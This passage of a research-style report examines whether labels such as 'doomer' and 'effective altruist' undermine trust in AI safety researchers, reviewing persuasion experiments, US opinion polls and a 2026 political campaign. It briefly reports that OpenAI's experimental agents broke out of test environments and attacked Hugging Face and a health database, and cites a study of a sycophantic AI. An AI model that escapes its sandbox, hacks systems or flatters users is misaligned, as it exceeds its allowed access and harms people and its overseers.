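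In three further studies of 150 to 199 people each, Douglas and colleagues found that participants preferred to use "conspiracy theory" for claims they already disbelieved or that the researchers had made less believable. The same could be true of "doomer". A columnist who uses the word probably rejected the forecast first, and a reader who finds extinction by AI far-fetched may think of the word even if the columnist doesn't use it.

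Wood's results may not fully carry over to "doomer," which is a name for a person. He suggests that films have made conspiracy theories seem exciting while portraying conspiracy theorists as paranoid, so the label could hurt the theorists more than it hurts their theories. His participants also answered anonymously, so they had no reason to fear that colleagues would think less of them for taking the accusations seriously.

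Researchers have also tested labels that name the author of a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and showed the rest no author.

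The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. According to the detailed results, 94.6% of participants who saw the AI label and 89.3% of those who saw the human label believed it, though the abstract gives 94.6% for the two groups together. But the label did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them, how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, with a margin of error from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more. The AI label could therefore have removed anywhere from none to about 30% of the message's effect.

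When Gallegos and colleagues excluded participants who did not believe the label, the gap grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. The researchers had chosen policies on which few Americans held firm views, and both labels described the author as an expert. "Effective altruist" and "doomer" suggest a motive or a temperament rather than expertise, so they could damage credibility more than "AI" does.

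Other experiments have found that labels affect some judgements more than others. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), British participants rated content as less accurate when it carried an AI label, but the label had few wider effects. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated comments, some of which contained faulty reasoning. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified the source they had seen, average trust was 3.69 for comments labelled as human and 2.88 for those labelled as AI. The source made no significant difference to participants' confidence in their own judgements.

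### Politics, motives and competence

Scientists' own behaviour can also affect their credibility. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post by him. According to Eos, the post had one of six levels of advocacy, from discussing evidence to calling for a specific policy. A co-author wrote in The Conversation that Wilson was as credible when he urged action on climate change as when he described new evidence. He kept his credibility when he asked for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants, and lost some only when he called for more nuclear power.

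Participants considered all of Wilson's posts more scientific than political, so the study did not test what happens when a scientist seems partisan. Conservatives found him less credible than other participants did, even when he advocated nothing. In a press release about the study, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to take them as "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

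Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, directly tested how scientists' apparent partisanship affects their credibility. They created profiles of fictional scientists with randomly chosen fields, ranks, genders and universities. Each profile had a Twitter biography and a real tweet that marked the scientist as politically neutral, or as a moderate or strong Democrat or Republican. A sample of 1,704 Americans rated the scientists' credibility from 0 to 10.

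| Scientist's apparent politics | Credibility compared with a neutral scientist |
|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | 11% lower |
| Moderate Democrat | 7% lower |
| Moderate Republican | 9% lower |
| Strong Republican | 39% lower |

The ratings depended heavily on the reader's party. Democrats rated strongly Republican scientists 60% less credible than neutral ones, and Republicans rated strongly Democratic scientists 26% less credible. But Republicans rated moderately Republican scientists 3% more credible than neutral ones. The main results held in a second sample of 2,000 people. Journalists, who help decide which findings the public hears about, reacted similarly. In a survey of 135 journalists, they rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and Democratic scientists 5% less credible, though the 5% difference could have been due to chance.

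These large effects fit the theory that people judge sources by partisan identity. But participants rated the scientists' research without reading any of it, so they had little besides politics to judge by. The scientists had also announced their politics themselves, whereas a researcher whom an opponent calls a doomer has not endorsed a party. Readers who distrust the opponent may also discount the label.

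Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, asked people about the claim itself, so their experiments are more relevant to credibility. In the first experiment, 439 American college students read scientific claims that were invented or unfamiliar. One was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers, "according to Dr. Martinez at the University of Oklahoma". Half of the 12 test claims came with another sentence criticising the research or the researcher. The other claims in the questionnaire disguised its purpose. The students rated each claim on a six-point scale and were told to judge whether it was true, not what they thought of the scientist.

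| What the extra sentence said | Average fall in the claim's rating (points) | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| The scientist fabricated data in the research behind the claim | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| The research had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Other researchers consider the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.11 |
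| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The first four effects were too close to tell apart, and the last two were not reliably different from zero. A conflict of interest therefore did about as much damage as a flaw in the evidence. Fraud in an earlier paper did at least as much as fraud in the research behind the claim, so the students were judging the scientist despite their instructions. That may have been reasonable, since someone who has fabricated data once may do it again.

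The more surprising result is that attacks on competence hardly affected the ratings, even though a reputation for sloppy work should matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to believe a study. Perhaps the students regarded that reputation as gossip, whereas a specific, checkable charge, such as eight years of paid consulting for the foot powder's manufacturer, gave them something definite to worry about.

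If people judge AI researchers in the same way, "an EA-linked foundation paid for this study" should hurt a study's credibility more than "the author is a doomer". The comparison with Dr. Martinez is loose, however, because the manufacturer would profit from his conclusion, while an EA-linked foundation doesn't make money when a model gives malicious answers. Critics would have to persuade readers that the foundation wants alarming results for some other reason.

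### How officials treat a labelled source

The political scientist Carey Doberstein asked public servants in British Columbia to rate the credibility of several policy studies, and switched the stated authors for half of the participants. UBC Okanagan's *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016) reports that many participants found a study more credible if they thought it came from a university than from a think tank or an advocacy group. A technical paper from a nonprofit institute in Berkeley could therefore be at a disadvantage even if no one calls its authors effective altruists.

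García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, went further by measuring what officials did. Earlier research had found that a Spanish town could attract more tourists by improving its Wikipedia page, which is cheap and has no obvious political slant. From the 5,678 municipalities in the experiment, the team randomly chose some whose local politicians would receive this finding. It came from a prominent left-wing or right-wing think tank, a left-wing or right-wing newspaper, or a foreign research institution with no obvious politics. They then checked whether the towns' Wikipedia pages had improved.

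Towns that heard from a source on their own side were over 65% more likely to act than towns that heard nothing. Towns that heard from the other side were not clearly more likely to act than the uninformed towns. The neutral institution's effect was nearly half that of a friendly think tank, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from the think tank's effect or from zero. Politicians were equally willing to open the full information whoever had sent it, so the difference arose after they knew what was being offered.

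A follow-up survey of 1,600 local policymakers suggests that the messenger affected their beliefs as well as their actions. They read published research showing that a policy they might have expected to work did harm. Those who received the research from a friendly or neutral think tank changed their minds much more than those who received it from an ideological opponent.

This is the best evidence that an ideological label can stop sound research from being used. But it concerns well-known institutions on the left and right, and politicians who knew which side they were on. The label "effective altruist" would have the same effect on American officials only if one party came to see the movement as an opponent.

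### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics of AI safety, including Gebru and Torres, say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

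In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they slightly raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fits critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. That result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

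In all groups, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for groups that want to mobilise the public over AI, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern rises more when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs than when they talk about extinction. They base this partly on a message test with 1,063 people.

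Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the distraction argument as it applies to individual readers. A person can worry about extinction and bias at the same time, so reading about one need not reduce concern about the other. The critics may still be right about hearings and budgets, because a legislative committee with time for one hearing or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. A survey of the public can't measure those choices.

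### Liking a name and believing a result

The British pilot's higher ratings for "AI safety" than for "longtermism" don't necessarily mean that people trust AI safety findings more, because AI safety is a goal that almost nobody opposes, while longtermism is a moral view that people can reject. Someone may rate AI safety six out of seven because she wants AI to be safe, and still doubt a particular experiment.

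People can also lose trust in a source they are judging directly without becoming less influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people interacted with an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Warnings that the system was sycophantic lowered people's moral trust in it by up to 0.18 standard deviations and made them think it less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. Likewise, people could think less of a "doomer" and still be more worried about AI after reading his article.

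The accusations in Barnes and colleagues' experiment, however, did lower belief. One likely reason is that they gave people grounds to doubt the claim, which a name alone doesn't do. Another is that the students had little to rely on besides Dr. Martinez's word, whereas GPT-4o's messages contained evidence and arguments that participants could assess themselves. The theory of source cues predicts this pattern, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm the theory.

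If this explanation is right, a label could hurt an experiment's credibility more when news reports give only its conclusion. A report that "AI safety researchers warn that models can turn malicious" leaves out the insecure code, the control models and the counts, so readers have to judge the claim by whether they trust AI safety researchers.

### The missing experiment

The insecure-code study would be a good test case, because few members of the public know its result. Everyone would read the same summary, and chance would decide how it described the authors:

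- "a team of computer scientists"
- "a team of computer scientists with ties to the effective altruism movement"
- "a team of computer scientists whom critics call 'AI doomers'"

All three versions have to include "computer scientists". Replacing it with "effective altruists" in one version would remove the authors' expertise as well as add an ideology, and the researchers couldn't tell which change had mattered. They should also avoid lying to participants. The second description is defensible because one author works at an organisation with roots in effective altruism. To use the third, they would need to find a critic who had used that word about the team, or choose a different study.

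The main question should measure belief by asking participants to answer from 0 to 100, for example, "If another laboratory repeated this experiment, how likely is it that it would get the same result?" Separate questions would measure legitimacy, by asking whether the authors should advise the government, and policy support, by asking whether companies should have to test models for this problem before release. Participants would say how much they liked the authors and how they remembered the description only at the end. Some people in the first group may remember a label they never saw, as Douglas and colleagues' results suggest.

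Half of each group could read a one-sentence version of the finding, and the other half could read a paragraph that explains the method. If people use the label as a source cue, the label should matter more to those who read only one sentence.

The number of participants needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups of equal size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people, or 15.7 / *d*². The table assumes that answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25.

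| Effect size (*d*) | Difference on the 100-point scale | People per group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 points | 390 | 780 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 points | 6,280 | 12,560 |

Wood's second experiment, with 802 people, was therefore about the right size to detect an effect of 0.2 but had little chance of detecting one of 0.1. Aiming for 0.1 seems reasonable, since a label that lowers belief in a finding by less than two or three points would not justify much worry. Comparing each label with the plain description requires two tests, and allowing for the extra risk of a false alarm raises the required sample to about 1,900 people in each of the three groups, or 5,700 in all. If two groups then showed no difference, the usual margin of error would rule out an effect much larger than 0.06.

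To detect a difference of 0.1 between one label's effect on Democrats and its effect on Republicans, the researchers would need about 12,600 people, four times as many as for the simple comparison of two groups. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 3,100. The larger difference is a sensible target, given how strongly Alabrese and colleagues' participants reacted to the other party's scientists.

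Many participants may not know the labels. Suppose one person in five knows what "effective altruism" is, and the label lowers belief by 0.4 among those people and has no effect on the rest. The average effect would be only 0.08, and the researchers would need about 2,450 people per group to detect it. If they instead asked about 1,000 people beforehand which movements they had heard of, and invited the 200 or so who knew effective altruism, about 100 per group would be enough. They should ask at least a week in advance and include several other movements in the list, so the question doesn't reveal the study's purpose.

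The same summary could go to congressional staff and to scientists who review papers, whose opinions have more direct consequences. Few of them would take part, so the study could detect only large effects. Doberstein's approach would help, because each person could rate several real findings, each with a randomly chosen description of the authors. If 200 reviewers rated six papers each, the researchers would have 1,200 ratings, though these would provide somewhat less information than ratings from 1,200 separate people because ratings from the same person are not independent.

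## Opinion polls: what the public knows and believes

A label can work as a source cue only for people who recognise it. Very few Americans can say what "effective altruism" means, although many more think they have heard of it. Worry about AI is much more common and was already widespread before Trump administration officials stepped up their attacks on the movement in September 2026.

### Who has heard of effective altruism?

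In 2023, YouGov reported that 22% of 1,000 Americans were familiar with effective altruism. Rethink Priorities replied in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* that this was very unlikely to be true. In its own survey of 6,130 people in spring 2022, 19% claimed to know the term, but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks.

In Pulse, a series of large surveys of American adults, Rethink Priorities shows people a list of terms and asks which they have heard of. Anyone who picks effective altruism and claims a basic understanding of it must then describe it in their own words. An answer passes the strict check if it clearly mentions a core idea, such as doing the most good through charity, names someone associated with the movement, or mentions a scandal. The looser check accepts vaguer answers. The 2024 figures come from the first wave, *Pulse 2024*.

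| Survey | Claimed to have heard of EA | Passed a looser check | Passed the strictest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022, before FTX collapsed | 19% | – | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 2% | Under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% or less |

Rethink Priorities saw no dramatic change in real awareness of effective altruism between 2022 and 2023, and no reliable change between the two Pulse waves. In 2025, only about one in eight people who claimed to know the term could roughly explain it. The rest had probably recognised the words "effective" and "altruism". Eight percent of respondents claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up, compared with only 5% for longtermism.

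A commenter on *How many people have heard of effective altruism* suggested that readers who doubt the absolute figures can still compare the terms with each other. Relative to the others, longtermism is practically unknown.

Real awareness peaks between the ages of 25 and 45, rises with income and education, and is two to three times as high among men as among women. Graduates of a few elite universities know the movement better than other graduates do. Congressional aides, journalists and scientists tend to come from these groups, so a national average probably understates how many of them would react to the label.

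Pollsters do not seem to have asked whether people know the terms "doomer" or "TESCREAL". Someone who has never heard "doomer" can at least guess that it is uncomplimentary, but someone new to "effective altruist" cannot guess that it might be.

### What FTX did to the movement's reputation

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 did not make effective altruism notorious among most Americans, because they did not know that the two were connected through Sam Bankman-Fried, who had publicly promoted the movement. In early 2025, 20% of Americans said they had heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% said they had heard of FTX, both slightly lower than in 2024. At most 2% knew what effective altruism was.

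Most of the few people who knew the movement liked it. In the 2025 survey, 65% to 70% of them were positive and 20% to 28% negative, depending on how strictly their knowledge was checked. In the 2024 survey, 51% of those who passed the strict check were positive and 38% negative. The apparent recovery may be chance, and Rethink Priorities did not find a reliable difference between the two surveys. One percent of the 5,600 people in the 2025 survey is 56, and a sample that small has a margin of error of about 13 points on a figure near 50%.

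People who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower than people who had not. Among those who passed the strict check, the average ratings were 4.4 and 5.6, and the gap was about as large under the looser check. The fraud probably explains some of this gap. But people who remember FTX also tend to follow financial and technology news, where they may have read other criticism of the movement, and nobody interviewed the same people before and after the collapse. The evidence therefore suggests that the fraud damaged the movement's reputation within a very small group, which may include many of the people who decide on grants and laws.

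A 2023 YouGov poll found that 81% of those who claimed to know effective altruism approved of it. Since most such people can't describe the movement, this mainly shows that its name sounds pleasant. Rethink Priorities got a more useful answer by giving a short description of effective altruism to people who had not heard of it. The description mentioned charity, factory farming and risks from AI, and 57% of these people were positive, 36% neutral and 7% negative.

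Democrats liked the description more than Republicans did (67% positive and 4% negative, against 50% and 10%). Approval had fallen slightly since 2024, with the largest drops among Republicans, older people and those with less education. Both the partisan gap and the decline came more than a year before the September 2026 attacks, so a later poll that finds Republicans less favorable toward the movement will not by itself show that the attacks changed their views.

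The one poll of effective altruism reported since the September attacks is hard to interpret. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, cites an October Economist article for the claim that the movement has majority support among people familiar with its ideas. Singer, who helped inspire the movement, was defending it, and he gives no figure, pollster or sample. The claim is plausible, since Pulse found the same in 2024 and 2025. But if millions of people learned the movement's name from the attacks without learning its ideas, a poll that excludes them would miss the attacks' effect on their opinions.

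### How many people believe in the risk?

Three American polls asked about AI and human survival in September and October 2026, and their results seem to disagree. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported on 16 September that 63% of respondents to a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk. Two weeks later, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reported on 21 October that only 33% saw a high risk of extinction in a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

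The polls' answer options probably explain most of the difference. Quinnipiac's 73% combines 38% who were "very" concerned with 35% who were "somewhat" concerned, and the first group is close in size to ABC's 33%. If another 30% of ABC's respondents thought the risk was moderate, its result would match Politico's exactly. About a third of Americans seem to be seriously alarmed about extinction, and another third seem uneasy.

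People worry more about other AI risks than about extinction. In the ABC poll, extinction was the risk that the fewest people rated as high, well behind hacking (73%) and lost jobs (65%). In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. AI researchers likewise named misuse far more often than extinction when O'Donovan and colleagues asked for their main worry.

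The public also does not divide its worries about AI as the researchers do. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities asked about 2,800 Americans to rate statements from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). On average, they rated a statement about bias and privacy 1.4, one about severe danger from AI 1.2, and one in favour of speeding up AI development −0.3. People who agreed with either of the first two tended to agree with the other. Even people who agreed with a statement that put ethics ahead of speculative harms tended to think AI was very dangerous.

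### Support for safety measures

Most Americans want tighter control of AI, and already did before September. In May, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between two policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that mandatory safety and security standards won every time.

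*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found similar results. Asked what they prioritised most when it came to AI, 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation. The published results don't name a sponsor, which would matter if the sponsor wanted to embarrass the president, since three of the four questions are about him. The choice was also easy, because respondents gave up nothing by picking "safety".

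Quinnipiac's question did mention a drawback, and 86% still supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. The supporters must include most Republicans. If Republicans make up 30% of adults, and all of the 14% who did not support the standards were Republicans, the remaining 16% would still be more than half of Republicans. When asked about the pace of AI, 47% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September that Americans preferred slowing to stopping.

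None of these people had to say whose advice the standards should follow, so the polls do not measure the legitimacy of AI safety researchers.

### Is concern becoming partisan?

If partisan identity makes people disbelieve labelled researchers, the gap between the parties on AI risk should have grown as Republican leaders used the label more, and at first sight it did. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) described AI as "a relatively nonpartisan issue" because almost equal shares of each party thought it was at least somewhat risky for society. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, found that Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious.

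| Question (2026) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison, July) | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| Safety is the priority (*Trump and AI*, 15–16 September) | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, 18–21 September) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| AI is bad for society (ABC News, October) | 63% | 58% | 47% |
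| High risk of human extinction (ABC News, October) | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| High risk of greater economic inequality (ABC News, October) | 66% | 57% | 36% |

The apparent change may come entirely from the wording. Almost everyone agrees that AI is at least somewhat risky, so that question leaves little room for a gap between the parties, whereas "very serious" separates people who are alarmed from those who are only uneasy. Democrats were also more worried than Republicans in the Pulse survey of early 2025. Before the September attacks, another YouGov survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

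Worry about extinction isn't especially partisan compared with other worries about AI. In the ABC poll, the parties differ by 16 points on extinction, about half the gap on economic inequality, which they disagreed about long before chatbots existed.

YouGov has the best evidence of a change over time because it has asked people the same question for years, about how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 Americans were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In a smaller survey that November, 43% were (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

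Conservatives therefore hardly changed their minds, while liberals became much more worried. Perhaps conservatives heard the same news and discounted it because their leaders did, as the theory of partisan identity predicts. Liberals may also have grown more worried because they distrusted the administration and the technology executives close to it. YouGov's summary dates the later figures only as "today", so the gap may have opened gradually over three years in which few politicians mentioned effective altruism.

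Republican voters had no firm party line on AI in mid-September. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of Donald Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% were not sure. More of them thought he put innovation first (42%) than safety (28%), while 73% put safety first themselves. If the administration keeps up its attacks, many of the undecided may adopt its view. The issue could also hurt the party. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published on 22 September, found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI and that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. A week later, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails (Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026)).

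### Why rising concern does not show that the attacks failed

Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the administration began its social media campaign, and cited the 63% figure from Politico's poll. But one poll can't show growth, and this one came too early to measure the campaign's effect. Newspapers were reporting it by 16 September, and the Pentagon's best-known post against effective altruism appeared only in mid-September, so many respondents had probably answered before the post appeared.

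A more basic difficulty is that the heads of AI companies were issuing their own warnings at the same time. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei spoke out the following week. There was also alarming news, which Singer mentions, that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health database. In an article about its own earlier poll, the online magazine The Argument observed that public opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real.

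Suppose these warnings and hacks alone would have raised the share of worried Americans from 50% to 65%, but the attacks persuaded 5% of Americans not to worry. A pollster would find that concern had risen ten points, to 60%. A commentator could then conclude that the attacks had backfired, even though they had reduced concern by five points.

Britain is a rough comparison, because people there heard the same warnings but were not the public that the American officials were trying to persuade. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry had risen there too in September, which suggests that concern can grow quickly without a backlash against the attacks. If a pollster had asked the same question in both countries before and after, and concern had risen by 15 points in Britain and 10 in the United States, the five-point difference would be a first estimate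 of how much the attacks had reduced American concern, though a crude one, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

The nearest thing to a before-and-after test in the United States is a Quinnipiac question asked in March and September, and the answers barely changed. In September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Either the warnings and the attacks both had little effect on these answers, or their effects cancelled out. Because the question was about daily life, people could also have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

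### Believing the warning but not the person who gives it

These polls all measure belief in a danger, not trust in the people who study it. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) presented the Politico result as a sign that Americans believe AI leaders when they say their technology could destroy humanity. But Quinnipiac found that only 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have been concerned while distrusting the company leaders who were warning them.

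Some of these people may have got their fear from other sources, such as films or news about hacked databases. Others may be afraid partly because of their distrust, as passengers would be if they thought their pilot was reckless. In either case, belief in the risk does not show that the public finds AI safety researchers credible. A campaign against effective altruists could destroy the researchers' standing without reducing anyone's fear of AI, and most polls would not detect the loss of standing.

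The closest measure of trust in researchers is a 2025 study in PNAS Nexus. It compared how Americans see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists the most negatively, largely because they worried about the unintended consequences of the work. But their views of AI scientists depended less on their politics than their views of climate scientists did.

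The comparison predates the 2026 attacks, and most respondents were probably thinking of the people who build AI. Safety researchers are AI scientists too, but they study unintended consequences. Someone who distrusts AI scientists for being careless might therefore trust a safety researcher more, or might not know the difference.

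## Case report: the campaign against "doomers" and effective altruism in American politics

The officials who attacked effective altruism in September 2026 repeated arguments that a few technology investors had been making for three years. The president they worked for signed a safety agreement with AI companies before the end of the month.

### From investors' essays to federal policy

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed an economist's account of Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers wanted the ban because they would profit from it. He compared believers in AI catastrophe to the Baptists, and company heads who ask for regulation to the bootleggers. He also wrote that experts on AI safety, ethics and risk "are paid to be doomers" and that readers should treat their statements accordingly,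 in effect advising readers to judge the experts' credibility by the label. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he put "existential risk" and "tech ethics" on one list of hostile ideas, though people in those two fields often disagree.

The same month, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described how Open Philanthropy funded fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. For congressional staff, "effective altruist" now suggested an undeclared sponsor. In the foot-powder experiment, this kind of specific charge lowered belief.

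In 2024, some opponents of California's SB 1047 dismissed it as the work of doomers. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how risky their use was, and he did not mention the sponsors' beliefs. Large companies, investors and several members of Congress had also opposed the bill on practical grounds, so the label may have contributed very little to its defeat.

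Donald Trump had said little about AI before he returned to office. In a 2024 conversation, he worried that a deepfake could start a nuclear war and said of AI, "We have to be very careful with it" (Smith, 2025, *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*). He also wanted to stay ahead of China, and his adviser David Sacks, an investor and podcast host, built a policy around that aim. According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), Sacks wanted to move fast, remove regulatory barriers and treat China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the main threat.

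In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when companies get regulators to serve their interests. Anthropic replied that startups were among its most important customers and that the California law it had just supported exempted smaller developers. The next month, Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires.

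### September 2026

Early in 2026, Anthropic objected to the military using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by calling the company a supply chain risk and ordering military contractors to stop doing business with it. In the same statement, he accused Anthropic of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to strong-arm the military.

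By the summer, warnings were coming from inside the industry. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. OpenAI then reported that its experimental agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his public warning. Duncan notes that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so he was not a safety researcher in the usual sense.

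Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it, and that a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported his call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

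Trump answered on Monday 14 September with six posts on his social network. *'I am the hoax buster'* (RTL Today, 2026), an AFP report, quotes him calling the fear that AI will destroy the world a hoax "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or global warming. He called opponents of AI "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a summit run by Sacks's podcast, and repeated over speakerphone that the fear of AI was a hoax. According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), Sacks and his co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming elections.

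The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, then criticized effective altruism by name. An account belonging to its technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (quoted in Scribner). On 16 September, a linked account posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the caption that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, explained the image to readers of a London student newspaper. The day after the post, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

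The following week, a memo by one of Trump's outside political advisers circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". (Some effective altruists work on the welfare of farmed shrimp.) He named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network, and noted that her husband once led an AI safety philanthropy. He also listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, without linking any of them to Amodei.

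Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had made roughly the same request as Amodei for a slower pace, so his views on AI cannot explain why Trump's allies chose him as the face of doomerism. His connections to effective altruism might explain it, but he had also quarrelled with the Pentagon, and Trump's allies disliked his politics. Sources told Curi and Caputo that he was an easy foil.

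### What the critics get right

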